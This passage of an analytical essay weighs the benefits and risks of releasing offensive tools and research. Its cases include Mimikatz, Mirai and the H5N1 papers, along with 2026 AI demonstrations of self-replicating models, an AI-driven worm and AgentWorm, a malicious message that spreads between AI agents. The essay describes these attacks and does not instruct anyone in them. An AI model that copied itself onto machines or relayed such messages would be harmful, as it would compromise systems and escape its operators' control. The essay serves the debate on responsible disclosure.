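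In 2013 Microsoft let customers turn off the feature that exposed passwords, and it later turned the feature off by default in Windows 10. It also released an update that brought several newer protections to older versions of Windows. A Microsoft employee mentioned Mimikatz by name when explaining that update in *KB2871997 and Wdigest*. This is strong evidence that the company had the tool in mind, though it doesn't show that Microsoft would have done nothing without it.

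The repair took years and was incomplete. Windows still included the old feature, and many organisations kept using machines that lacked the change, so CIO expected Mimikatz to remain a powerful tool for many years. People who cite Mimikatz as a success and people who cite it as a disaster can both be right, because Delpy got his fix but attackers could still use the tool on many computers.

### Code that criminals gave away

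Defenders can learn from a release even if it was made without good intentions. The Mirai botnet was a network of hijacked home devices, such as cameras and routers, that its operators used to flood websites with traffic. It briefly knocked the journalist Brian Krebs's website offline. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* reports that it had infected more than 600,000 devices at its peak.

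At the end of September 2016, somebody posted the Mirai botnet's source code on a hackers' forum, with no educational purpose and no safeguard. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, found that the release led to many new variants, run by competing operators. One variant caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom that November, and police arrested a suspect three months later.

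Figures from Joven (2018), in *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath*, suggest how much of the malware for such devices came to be Mirai.

| Year | Malware samples for connected devices | Mirai's approximate share | Mirai samples, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13,281 | 3% | 400 |
| 2017 | 33,918 | 49% | 16,600 |
| 2018 | 80,853 | 31% | 25,100 |

The jump in 2017 is consistent with the release causing a wave of copying, although eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* notes that several variants existed before the code became public. Joven also lists four earlier botnets whose code had leaked, the oldest in 2008, so attackers could have built on those instead. Their preference for Mirai suggests it was better, or at least better known, and that a new release can matter even when similar code is already available.

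Defenders also used the code. Antonakakis and colleagues relied on it to work out how to measure the botnet and follow its variants. This was useful, but the release had also made the outbreak they were studying worse. The devices were hard to protect because their owners rarely monitored or updated them. The researchers linked the passwords on Mirai's list to 84 different devices or manufacturers, so no single company could have fixed the problem the way Dropbox could fix its website.

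### Counting who uses public tools

People in computer security have argued for more than a decade about whether to publish offensive tools, mostly from personal experience. Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer wrote in *The OST map* that researchers had offered little evidence for either side, and he tried to supply some.

According to a news report reposted on MalwareTips, a security forum, he gathered 129 open-source tools and searched malware samples and published investigations for signs of them. He then mapped which attackers used which tools. The users included Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, so public code was helping not only beginners.

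Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, summarises critics' argument that publishing free tools spares attackers the work of developing their own. A group that has to spend six months writing software has less time for attacks. Public tools also help criminals hide, because an intrusion that uses a common testing program may look like an authorised test.

Supporters reply that testers need real tools. To find out whether it could withstand an intruder, a company has to let someone try what an intruder would try. It can't learn this from a harmless stand-in such as the EICAR file. Virus Bulletin's *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020) adds that published tools help train new researchers and help defenders prepare for newly discovered techniques.

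Litvak's map shows that attackers use public tools, but not what they would have done without them. A state-backed group might have written its own in a few weeks. The map may also exaggerate how much attackers depend on public code, because analysts can recognise a well-known program more easily than a private one. It also doesn't count the attacks that testers prevented by using the same tools.

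Attackers who copy a public tool save effort, but they also become easier to spot because defenders can recognise the public code. Litvak told The Daily Swig (*Malware cartographers offer their insights*) that he had developed a way to detect malware by the public code inside it. Intezer had used its mapping project to find Lazarus programs that almost no security product had detected.

This could apply to Costanza. If most unstoppable agents were adapted from Russell's code, defenders could learn to recognise them, and an exchange might refuse to deal with them. That would help even if nobody could stop the agents. But defenders would have to look for the resemblance, and an attacker might remove it by using an AI model to rewrite the code.

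The argument about testing supports Russell's case less strongly. A cloud company could in principle run a copy of Costanza to check whether its staff would notice a hidden agent. But when people began publishing tools for red teams, the testers who attack an organisation with its permission, those teams were already testing defences, whereas no comparable profession tests defences against unstoppable agents.

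### Two AI tools from 2025

On August 27, 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered PromptLock, the first ransomware to use an AI model to carry out its attacks. Two days later ESET learned that the program came from New York University. A doctoral student, Md Raz, and his colleagues had built it to show that language models could run a whole ransomware attack by themselves. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, where ESET found it (iTnews, *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*).

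ESET was partly right, since its announcement had already described PromptLock as a proof of concept. The researchers also had a safeguard that Sen lacked, because their program doesn't work outside a laboratory, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*. None of the accounts reports that criminals used it. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* notes that criminals were already using AI for extortion by other means, so any similar attack since then may not have drawn on the university's work.

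This prototype attracted far more attention than Costanza, even though people couldn't readily use it. Much of that attention came because it was mistaken for a criminal's work, and unexplained ransomware alarms security companies in a way that a charity does not. A researcher can't responsibly plan to be mistaken for a criminal, but the episode weakens the claim that a warning needs a complete, reusable system behind it. Raz and his colleagues had a paper and a program that worked only under their own conditions, and security companies around the world heard about their work within days.

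HexStrike AI, released the same summer, is built more like Costanza. It lets AI models operate more than 150 existing security tools, so its developer largely combined things that people could already get. The Hacker News' *Threat Actors Weaponize HexStrike AI* (2025) lists its stated purposes as authorised testing, hunting for flaws that companies pay people to report, and hacking competitions.

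The security company Check Point reported almost immediately, in *Hexstrike AI*, that people on criminal forums were discussing how to use the tool against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix products within hours of its release. They claimed that it cut the time needed for an attack from days to less than ten minutes.

The evidence of actual harm is weaker than some headlines suggested. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* traces the claims to screenshots of posts by alleged attackers, who had an incentive to boast. The Hacker News wrote more cautiously that criminals were "attempting" to use the tool. Attackers may well have succeeded, but forum posts aren't enough to tell how many attacks happened only because of the tool.

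HexStrike is still evidence against the argument that combining public parts adds nothing. If the parts had been enough, criminals would have had little reason to get excited about the combination. But they had an immediate use for HexStrike, and nobody seems to have been as eager for Costanza.

### Why some tools led to repairs and others to copies

| Release | Safeguards | Misuse | Defensive change | Strength of the evidence on cause |
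|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Tear and EDA2 | Deliberate weaknesses, test folder | Many criminal versions | Free decryption tools | Strong for the copies, weak for total harm |
| Firesheep | None announced | Unknown, despite wide use | Websites encrypted more pages | Strong for one browser extension, moderate for websites |
| Mimikatz | None known | Lasting value to attackers | Microsoft changed Windows | Fairly strong, since Microsoft named it |
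| Mirai | None | Many competing botnets | Researchers could track variants | Strong for the copies, though some came earlier |
| New York University prototype | Worked only in a laboratory | None reported | Publicity | Strong for the publicity |
| HexStrike AI | Stated purpose only | Attackers' own claims | None reported | Weak |

The developers' intentions don't explain the pattern, since Sen meant well and criminals still copied his tool. The potential for misuse doesn't explain it either, because Firesheep and Mimikatz were also harmful in the wrong hands.

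Firesheep and Mimikatz led to fixes because each exposed a weakness in products that identifiable companies controlled. Dropbox could encrypt its pages without waiting for anyone else, and Microsoft could change Windows. Each tool's developer also made a specific demand. Hidden Tear exposed no mistake that a company could correct, because ransomware misuses ordinary encryption that everyone else depends on. Mirai exploited a mistake, but so many manufacturers had made it, and so few owners updated their devices, that no company could fix it.

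Fixing the weakness a tool exploits reduces the number of targets over time, though people may still copy the tool, as they did with Mimikatz. Without a fix, the only limits on a released tool are how hard it is to use and how much people want to use it.

By this test, Costanza is like Hidden Tear, because its release also reveals no mistake that a company could correct. The best reason to expect fewer copies is that Costanza is currently expensive and awkward to misuse, though that may change.

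These six cases are a poor sample, however. People remember them because something dramatic followed, and most releases have no such sequel. Suppose developers publish 1,000 tools, of which 20 cause a notorious outbreak and 5 prompt a celebrated repair. Somebody who has heard only of those 25 will conclude that 80% of releases end in disaster, when the true figure is

20 ÷ 1,000 = 2%

The same person will also overestimate the chance of a repair, putting it at 20% when it is 0.5%. People can also underestimate misuse and repairs, because the news may never report quiet misuse or a company that silently improves its defences after reading somebody's code.

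Litvak's 129 tools come closer to a fair sample, but he recorded which attackers used them, not whether releasing them did more good than harm. Costanza is an example of this sampling problem, because hardly anyone has heard of it and it is likely to enter a list like this only if somebody uses it to do serious harm.

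## The gain-of-function debate

Biologists argued about two bird flu studies before they were published, so they had to predict what publication would teach health officials and what it would give an attacker. The similar arguments about Hidden Tear and Firesheep took place after the code was online. Russell's case for releasing Costanza depends on the same kind of prediction the biologists had to make.

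### What the term covers

In the broad sense, gain-of-function research is any work in which a genetic change gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of it has nothing to do with germs. Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, found 20,099 papers with the term in the title or abstract. Nearly three quarters dealt with mutations, mostly in human genes, and mentioned no microbe. Only 145 appeared to concern dangerous research, or

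145 ÷ 20,099 ≈ 0.7%

and 59 of those were reviews, commentaries or policy papers. Searching for the term is also a poor way to find dangerous work, because most researchers whose experiments would qualify don't use it.

The public argument is about a much narrower class of research, which could make a germ deadlier, more contagious or harder to treat. American officials have given this class several names since 2012 and now call it "dangerous gain-of-function research". The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sets two tests for it. The work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily or recreating an extinct one. It must also be capable of seriously harming society, for example by causing a surge of patients that hospitals can't handle.

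### Two papers about bird flu

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. In 2011 scientists didn't know whether it could evolve to spread easily among mammals. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, each produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research.

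According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta that September, so the main finding was public before any official had considered how to publish it. He sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both. Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power over the journals and could only advise.

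The board first advised the researchers to publish their conclusions but leave out details that would help someone misuse the work. Health officials would learn that H5N1 could cause a pandemic, and the method would stay private. Russell could have done much the same by running Costanza in public without releasing its code.

Many scientists disliked this plan. The virologist Vincent Racaniello told Zimmer, in *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, that the purpose of a scientific paper is to let others repeat the work. He also argued that nobody could tell from ferrets how the virus would behave in people, so the finding enabled nothing "except more experiments". In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this kind of research for 60 days while the argument went on, but the pause lasted about a year.

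In December 2011 the World Health Organization warned that the research could undermine a new international agreement on preparing for pandemic flu. The warning appears in a list of official statements in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The agreement depended on countries sharing virus samples, and a country that shares them may resent being refused the results. In February 2012 participants at a meeting at the organisation favoured publishing both papers in full.

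### Why the board changed its mind

The board met again in March 2012 to read revised versions of the papers, question both scientists and hear a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. They no longer thought the papers would help anyone cause harm in the near future, because the viruses described didn't appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New information from the field also suggested that knowing about particular mutations could improve the monitoring of wild viruses. And they feared that withholding the results would damage cooperation with countries where H5N1 was circulating.

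Fouchier focused on the risk of the research and Kawaoka on its benefit. MDedge reports that Fouchier told a meeting in February that his virus was less contagious and less dangerous than early press reports had suggested. Kawaoka told Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that the board had come to understand the work's value for public health, since circulating viruses were already close to the ones in his laboratory.

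Six members were unconvinced. They thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone misuse the research, and that his modified viruses seemed about as dangerous as the original. They also doubted the benefits. Wild viruses might evolve differently, and health officials could then waste effort looking for the wrong mutations. Even if officials looked for the right ones, the monitoring system was too slow to catch a highly contagious flu before it spread.

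18 specialists with the same papers and secret briefing disagreed about whether the virus was still lethal, which is a question of fact. This should worry a developer who decides alone that a release is safe. But the disagreement doesn't show which side was right, and no one is known to have misused either paper in the fourteen years since.

The majority also set the condition that later versions leave out any information that would let someone build a virus both highly lethal and contagious among mammals. The board had approved two papers that it considered not to contain complete instructions, so its decision gives little support to publishing a complete system like Costanza. All 18 members agreed that the government urgently needed a way to share sensitive details only with people who had a legitimate use for them.

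In April the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) endorsed the research as critically important for detecting and defending against the virus. The journals published Kawaoka's paper in May and Fouchier's in June.

### What the papers taught

Supporters claimed that the papers would raise awareness of the threat, improve the monitoring of wild viruses and help with vaccines. *Dual-use decision making* lists awareness first but treats the practical uses as more significant. Awareness is the benefit most like Russell's warning, and here the virologists had a good case, because the experiments showed that H5N1 could spread between mammals, which scientists had been unsure about. But health officials could have learned that from the conclusions alone, as the board had first proposed.

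Publishing the methods therefore has to be justified mainly by their practical uses. In *Influenza Gain-of-Function Experiments* (2014), Schultz-Cherry, Webby and colleagues defended the role of such experiments in choosing vaccine viruses and preparing for pandemics. Many of them worked at the World Health Organization's flu centres, which advise on those choices, so their view deserves some weight.

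Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, replied that people had developed many vaccines without understanding in detail how a germ spreads. Laboratory experiments test only a few of the routes a virus might take, so nobody could know whether a vaccine against the laboratory strain would match the next pandemic. They thought a vaccine against all flu strains might be a better investment. *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), an ethical analysis, adds that the 2009 swine flu suggested early detection might not help much, because little can contain a pandemic strain once it emerges.

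Five years after publication, Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017), in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?*, concluded that the expected benefits "have yet to materialize". That criticism is fair for vaccines but less so for monitoring, since a list of worrying mutations might prove useful only when a dangerous strain appears.

Both sides relied on the fact that results in ferrets may not apply to people. Racaniello used this doubt to argue that the papers were safe, and Lipsitch and Galvani used it to argue that they weren't very useful. Anyone who accepts the doubt for one purpose should accept it for the other, because a result that may not apply to people is less valuable to both health officials and attackers. There is much less doubt of this kind about Costanza, because the released code is the code that ran. That makes the release better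 evidence than a ferret study and also more useful to copy.

### From review to prohibition

The dispute showed that the United States had no general policy on making germs better able to cause a pandemic. The table draws on the histories by Epstein and by Godbold and colleagues.

| Date | What the government did | Research affected |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Required agencies to weigh the risks and plan for them | Work with 15 listed germs and toxins expected to have one of seven effects |
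| October 2014 | Paused funding | Work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals |
| December 2017 | Made the health department review each project before funding | Work expected to enhance germs already capable of causing a pandemic |
| May 2024 | Merged and widened the rules, starting in May 2025 | Work with more than 100 germs and toxins, and a broader class of pandemic threats |
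| May 2025 | Suspended funding and ordered new rules | "Dangerous" gain-of-function research on any germ or toxin |
| July 2026 | Banned funding | The same, including mirror organisms |

Safety lapses at government laboratories prompted the 2014 pause. In one, staff found vials of smallpox virus that should have been removed or destroyed 35 years earlier. The lapses showed that even the best-run laboratories make mistakes, though none involved an enhanced germ. Agencies could still fund a paused project if it was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The 2017 framework replaced the pause.

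A 2013 framework for H5N1 research allowed funding for an enhanced virus only if nature could also produce one like it. Without this rule, scientists might build a virus to prepare for a threat that would never have existed otherwise. Epstein calls this rule the "No Blue Sky" principle, considers it the most important of the period, and regrets that the 2024 policy left it out.

Costanza would probably pass an equivalent test, because other people were trying to build unstoppable agents before Russell released his. But passing shows only that the threat would exist without the demonstration, not that anybody needs the code to prepare for it.

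The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that the 2024 policy was narrower than an earlier proposal. The policy pleased people who usually disagree. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist who worried about blocking useful work, was also largely positive.

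The policy never took effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* gives its starting date as May 6, 2025, but on May 5 President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. At the signing, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said that gain-of-function research "does not protect us from pandemics", according to Reason (2025). The replacement came out on July 28, 2026, almost eleven months late.

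Under the new policy, the government will not pay for dangerous gain-of-function research at home or abroad. An independent body must review projects that might fall under the ban, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The ban covers only federal money, though officials are considering how to deal with private research.

Lipsitch and Gronvall both criticized the new U.S. rules on risky pathogen research. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch as saying that in practice the policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall thought it was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 are still paused, and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is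 treatable. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting the work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance. A search in early December found no announcement. In September, NIH had said on its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page that the suspended projects would stay paused until the agency had its own rules in place.

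The policy adds little on the question that began the dispute. It suggests that journals consider creating procedures for reviewing risky papers, and that editors consider scrutinizing those papers more than usual. As in 2012, this is only advice. Funding rules also don't apply to a person who pays for his own project, as Russell apparently did. Giordano and DiEuliis (2025), in *Dual use and gain-of-function research*, point out that these rules don't bind other countries either, and may give rivals an advantage.

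### A virus rebuilt to prove a point

In January 2018, David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta and Seth Lederman of Tonix Pharmaceuticals reported in *PLOS ONE* that they had built horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox isn't considered a serious danger to people, but it is a close relative of smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Only two laboratories officially hold smallpox virus, but guarding them would no longer be enough if someone could build the virus from scratch.

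Defenders of the paper said it proved only what experts already knew. Other scientists had built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and advisers to the World Health Organization had already concluded that somebody could recreate smallpox. Evans wanted people to accept this and start planning for it. His group, funded by Tonix, also hoped horsepox would make a safer smallpox vaccine. A committee at the journal agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks.

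Critics replied that a published success removes much of the doubt an attacker would still have after reading an expert's prediction that the project should be possible. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity researcher at George Mason University, argued that the work brought the return of smallpox closer and that the case for a new vaccine was weak, since safer ones already existed. Others noted that a natural sample of horsepox was in storage, so a vaccine developer didn't necessarily need to build the virus.

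The defence has the same problem as Russell's. The paper could serve as a warning only if some officials still doubted that smallpox could be rebuilt, and in that case some attackers may have doubted it too.

Two journals reportedly rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* accepted it. When several people can each release something, the most willing one decides for everybody, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

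It isn't clear whether the 2026 ban would cover the horsepox work. Recreating an extinct germ is one of the seven listed outcomes, but the research must also be capable of serious harm, and horsepox itself causes little. The U.S. government does count "an information hazard" as a possible harm, meaning harm that comes from what people learn. A reviewer considering that hazard would ask what else the method makes possible. Asking the same question about Costanza would lead a reviewer to examine the deployment stack, not just the charity.

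### A warning without a demonstration

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life uses the same form of each basic building block. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has built one, but by 2024 several laboratories were working on the parts.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to make mirror cells themselves, warned in *Science* that nobody should build a mirror bacterium. In a technical report of about 300 pages, they explained that immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules and might miss a mirror bacterium. Natural predators might not be able to digest it either, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. They estimated that building one was at least ten years away, and asked funders not to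 support attempts unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

As far as anyone knows, mirror bacteria have never existed in nature, so building one to demonstrate the danger would have created that danger. Epstein's rule was meant to prevent this.

The warning appears to have worked, at least in Washington. Nineteen months later, the new American policy banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms. It gives no reason for including them, but the idea had received little official attention before the scientists raised it. According to Huxiu, no government has passed a law against mirror life, and some scientists think a ban is premature. One weakness of the warning is that nobody can responsibly test it directly, so a sceptic can say the danger is imaginary.

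This is the clearest evidence in biology against the premise that people need a working example before they will act. But the comparison with Costanza isn't entirely fair. The 38 scientists included Nobel laureates writing in one of the world's leading journals, whereas Russell was a lone developer posting on a forum. Marino and Juels also gave a written warning about AI agents with cryptocurrency, and they got no such response. The mirror life group made a more specific request, asking funders not to pay for one particular goal. They also had more time, because a malicious reader who learned from them that mirror bacteria would be dangerous still couldn't build one for at least a decade. A malicious reader of a warning about unstoppable agents could already obtain all the parts in May 2026.

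### Viruses designed by AI

In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported that AI models had designed complete, working virus genomes. The models had learned from the DNA of other organisms, much as a language model learns from text. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and are harmless to people. Doctors sometimes use them to treat infections that antibiotics can't cure. The group tested about 300 designs and 16 worked, so the success rate was

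16 ÷ 300 ≈ 5%

The scientists chose a well-studied phage that infects harmless laboratory bacteria, and the models' developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Like Russell's four permitted actions, these choices made the demonstration itself safe, but another developer could choose different data.

The debate was about whether the method would work for dangerous viruses. The geneticist Craig Venter urged extreme caution about using it to enhance them. Others thought extending the method to such viruses would be harder than it looked. The phage had one of the smallest genomes known, scientists had studied it for decades, and the group used it as a template. The group could also test hundreds of designs safely and quickly. Somebody designing a virus that infects people would have no comparable way to find the few designs that work.

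The phage experiment can't settle this, because the decisive test would be to make a dangerous virus. Avoiding that test makes a harmless demonstration easy to defend, but it leaves people arguing about the case that worries them. Costanza leaves less to argue about, because replacing its list of permitted actions means rewriting part of a program, whereas replacing a phage with a human virus would be a new research project. Nobody knows, however, whether hosts would run the modified program.

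The 2026 policy treats design and construction differently. Scientists may use federal money to design a new germ on a computer, unless the work involves a country or organisation the government distrusts. The ban applies if they plan to make a dangerous one. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy calls for monitoring AI's role in such research but doesn't ban it. The distinction makes sense in biology, where a design does nothing until someone with a laboratory builds it. Software has no such gap between design and construction, because a finished design for a program is already a program.

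### What carries over to Costanza

Readers keep what they learned from a paper even if the journal retracts it. Russell's code is just as hard to recall, and any agents that people launched from it would keep running. A review therefore has to happen before publication to be of much use. The H5N1 papers got one because two journals and a government noticed them in time. Russell posted his code without consulting anyone, and there was no obvious organization to consult.

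Biologists still disagree about what the H5N1 papers achieved, so it is unreasonable to expect agreement about Costanza after seven months. But the virologists could say who would use their results. Laboratories that monitor wild viruses could look for particular mutations, and vaccine committees could take those mutations into account. Critics doubted this would help much, but they had a specific claim to test.

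In both fields, most of the risk falls on people who had no say. A virologist who publishes a striking result gets the credit, while the whole world shares the danger of a pandemic. Costanza's donors and hosts have chosen to take part, but the victims of a harmful copy would not have. Since 2013, the US government has tried to address this problem by having people outside the funding agency review the riskiest projects, but a developer who releases his own project faces no such check.

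The largest difference is in how the harm could happen and how far it could spread. A virus can escape from a laboratory even if everyone involved means well, and then copy itself in anyone it infects. In 2014, Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a public health researcher, estimated that a year of work on contagious, lethal flu in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. They put the expected toll, the average over all possible outcomes, at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. For instance, a 0.01% chance of 20 million deaths averages out at

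0.0001 × 20,000,000 = 2,000

Fouchier published a far lower estimate. Even so, nothing about Costanza suggests harm on that scale. It can't copy itself, and someone has to launch each new copy and pay for its decisions. Rules strict enough for pandemic flu would be excessive for a program that gives away small sums of money.

Costanza compares badly with the H5N1 papers because it is easier to copy. Even with the papers in hand, repeating the H5N1 work takes a laboratory, materials and years of training, and much of the skill isn't written down anywhere. Anyone who downloads Russell's code already has the working system and needs only to change it, fund it and attract hosts. Racaniello could argue that Fouchier's paper enabled nothing except more experiments, but Russell can't say the same about a program that has already run.

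## Who decides, and what can be held back

In 2011 the biosecurity board wanted the bird flu researchers to publish their conclusions and keep their methods private. The journals eventually published both papers with their methods, so nobody found out how well the compromise would have worked. In spring 2026 three groups of AI researchers faced a similar choice, and two held something back. Their experience tests the premise that working code shows a threat better than a description or a closed demonstration. If a partial release persuades people just as well, the premise doesn't justify Russell's decision to publish everything.

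### Three demonstrations from 2026

All three groups studied programs that spread by themselves, which Costanza can't do.

Palisade Research, an American organisation, released the most. In May, Air and colleagues showed that AI models could break into deliberately vulnerable computers and copy themselves onto them. They made all their experimental infrastructure public, and according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, anyone can read the transcripts too. The paper warns that criminals and states have reasons to use such programs, but its main text doesn't explain why publishing the infrastructure was worth the risk. Palisade could argue that it gave attackers little, because the models were already public and the test computers were much easier to break into than real ones. But defenders also learn less about real computers from an easy test.

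A group led from the University of Toronto was more cautious. In June, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that a worm powered by a freely downloadable AI model could adapt its attacks as it spread through an isolated test network. They put their discussion of the danger of publishing ahead of the paper's introduction. They left out parts of the method, and they add on their website that they also withheld the model's name and won't release the code publicly. They had also limited the risk at the design stage by giving the worm no ability to hide.

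Before publishing, the Toronto group consulted university officials and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat. It is working with the university on a process for vetted researchers to request the code. It also plans to publish the test network, so that others can try defences in the same conditions without automatically getting the worm.

In March, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed in *ClawWorm* that a malicious message could spread from one AI agent to another on OpenClaw, a popular open-source system for running agents. They later renamed the attack AgentWorm. They reported the problem to OpenClaw's developers before submitting the paper, and withheld the components that would most help an attacker. In the first version of the paper, they promised to release the code once the disclosure process was over. In a later version, they promise only material that helps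 defenders, and plan to agree on its scope with OpenClaw. However, a minimal implementation is public, so they were less strict than the Toronto group.

| Demonstration | Whom the makers told first | What they held back | Whether they could stop what they ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade's self-copying models | Nobody named | Little or nothing | Yes |
| The Toronto worm | University and Canadian government | Parts of the method, the model's name, the code | Yes |
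| AgentWorm | OpenClaw's developers | Key components | Yes |
| Costanza | Nobody named | Little or nothing | No |

The AgentWorm group could follow the ordinary rules of coordinated disclosure because OpenClaw's developers could change their software. The Toronto group had no single company to notify, since its worm could exploit weaknesses in many companies' products. Russell's position is closer to the Toronto group's, whose case shows that a researcher without a vendor can still tell somebody. A lone developer has no university to make introductions, but he can write to a national cyber security agency. The agency might not reply, but writing to it would take little effort.

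### Whether holding back cost them an audience

The Toronto paper made the news despite its redactions. A New York Times article, which also ran in The Star as *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), said the researchers had removed some details. Gizmodo's *A Fundamentally New Threat* also reported the omissions and compared them to AI companies' decisions to share their most powerful models with only a few organisations.

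Outside experts took the work seriously without seeing the code. *A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026) quotes three of them. Gary McGraw, who runs a non-profit on AI security, called the finding "bigger than Mythos", Anthropic's restricted model. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defences, called it an important warning sign but pointed out that the targets were intentionally vulnerable, whereas real companies have monitoring and other controls. Dan Lahav, who heads another security company, told the Times much the same. None of them complained in these articles about the missing details.

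Palisade published everything, but its study still met with similar caution. The study also got international coverage, including Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026). But the experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought it was too soon to panic, and worried more about criminals using AI agents than about AI getting out of control on its own. Few journalists will download and run an experiment. They rely on a researcher's reputation and on what other experts think.

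There is much less evidence about policymakers. On June 24, 22 days after the Toronto paper appeared, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) urged organisations across Canada to act on the risks from advanced AI. The Centre presented its statement as following a joint warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Canada, the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The researchers had briefed the government, so the paper may also have had some influence, but no public evidence shows that it did. There is also no sign that a government acted because Palisade had released its code.

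Mythos is better evidence that officials will respond to something they can't download. In April 2026, Anthropic said the model was too powerful to share with the public. *AI Minister to meet with Anthropic on cyber risks* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, arranged to meet the company's leaders that month. But a minister has many reasons to meet a company of Anthropic's size, and Solomon might not have answered an email from Russell.

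Politicians will also attend a closed demonstration. AI Law Wiki's *News House Jailbroken AI Demo Federal Framework 2026* (2026) describes a private session in April where members of the US House of Representatives tried AI models with and without their safety protections. The organisers concealed the models' names, so the members could see the danger without learning which model to download. A congressional committee arranged the session with a centre backed by the Department of Homeland Security, which a lone developer couldn't easily have done. It isn't clear whether the session changed anyone's mind.

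Three papers are too few to show that redaction makes a warning more persuasive. The Toronto group also had a well-known laboratory, a university press office and a frightening subject. But the premise depends on releasing code making a warning more persuasive, and these cases provide no evidence of that. Costanza's code was fully public but attracted hardly any attention.

The premise is stronger for specialists. Earlier studies had judged small open-weight models too weak for this kind of attack, so the Toronto result was surprising, and surprising results are the ones other scientists most want to repeat. They can't do that without the code, and when the paper came out the university was still working out how to vet them. Redaction therefore did little to hurt the Toronto group's press coverage, but it made the result harder to check for the people best able to do so.

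### Leaving the details with a third party

Tiered access is meant to reduce that drawback. The public gets the findings, and people who can show a legitimate need get the rest. Wittmann and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, used this approach for *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025.

Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to spot dangerous orders. Wittmann and colleagues found that the software could miss dangerous sequences that AI had redesigned. They told the people responsible for the software, who improved it before the paper appeared. The improved software missed a small share of the sequences, so the full data would still have been useful to an attacker.

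The researchers gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation based in Geneva. Anyone who wants the material applies to IBBIS, which checks who they are and what they intend to do with it. IBBIS sorts the material by how dangerous it would be if misused, so an applicant may get one part without another. Successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use it. The rules also allow IBBIS to release more widely any material that stops being dangerous.

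Using a third party has some advantages over letting the authors decide. Researchers change jobs and stop answering emails, and they may be slow to help a rival who wants to prove them wrong. A company might refuse a competitor. An organisation whose job is to answer requests has less reason to neglect them or turn them down out of rivalry, although somebody has to pay for it as long as the material stays dangerous.

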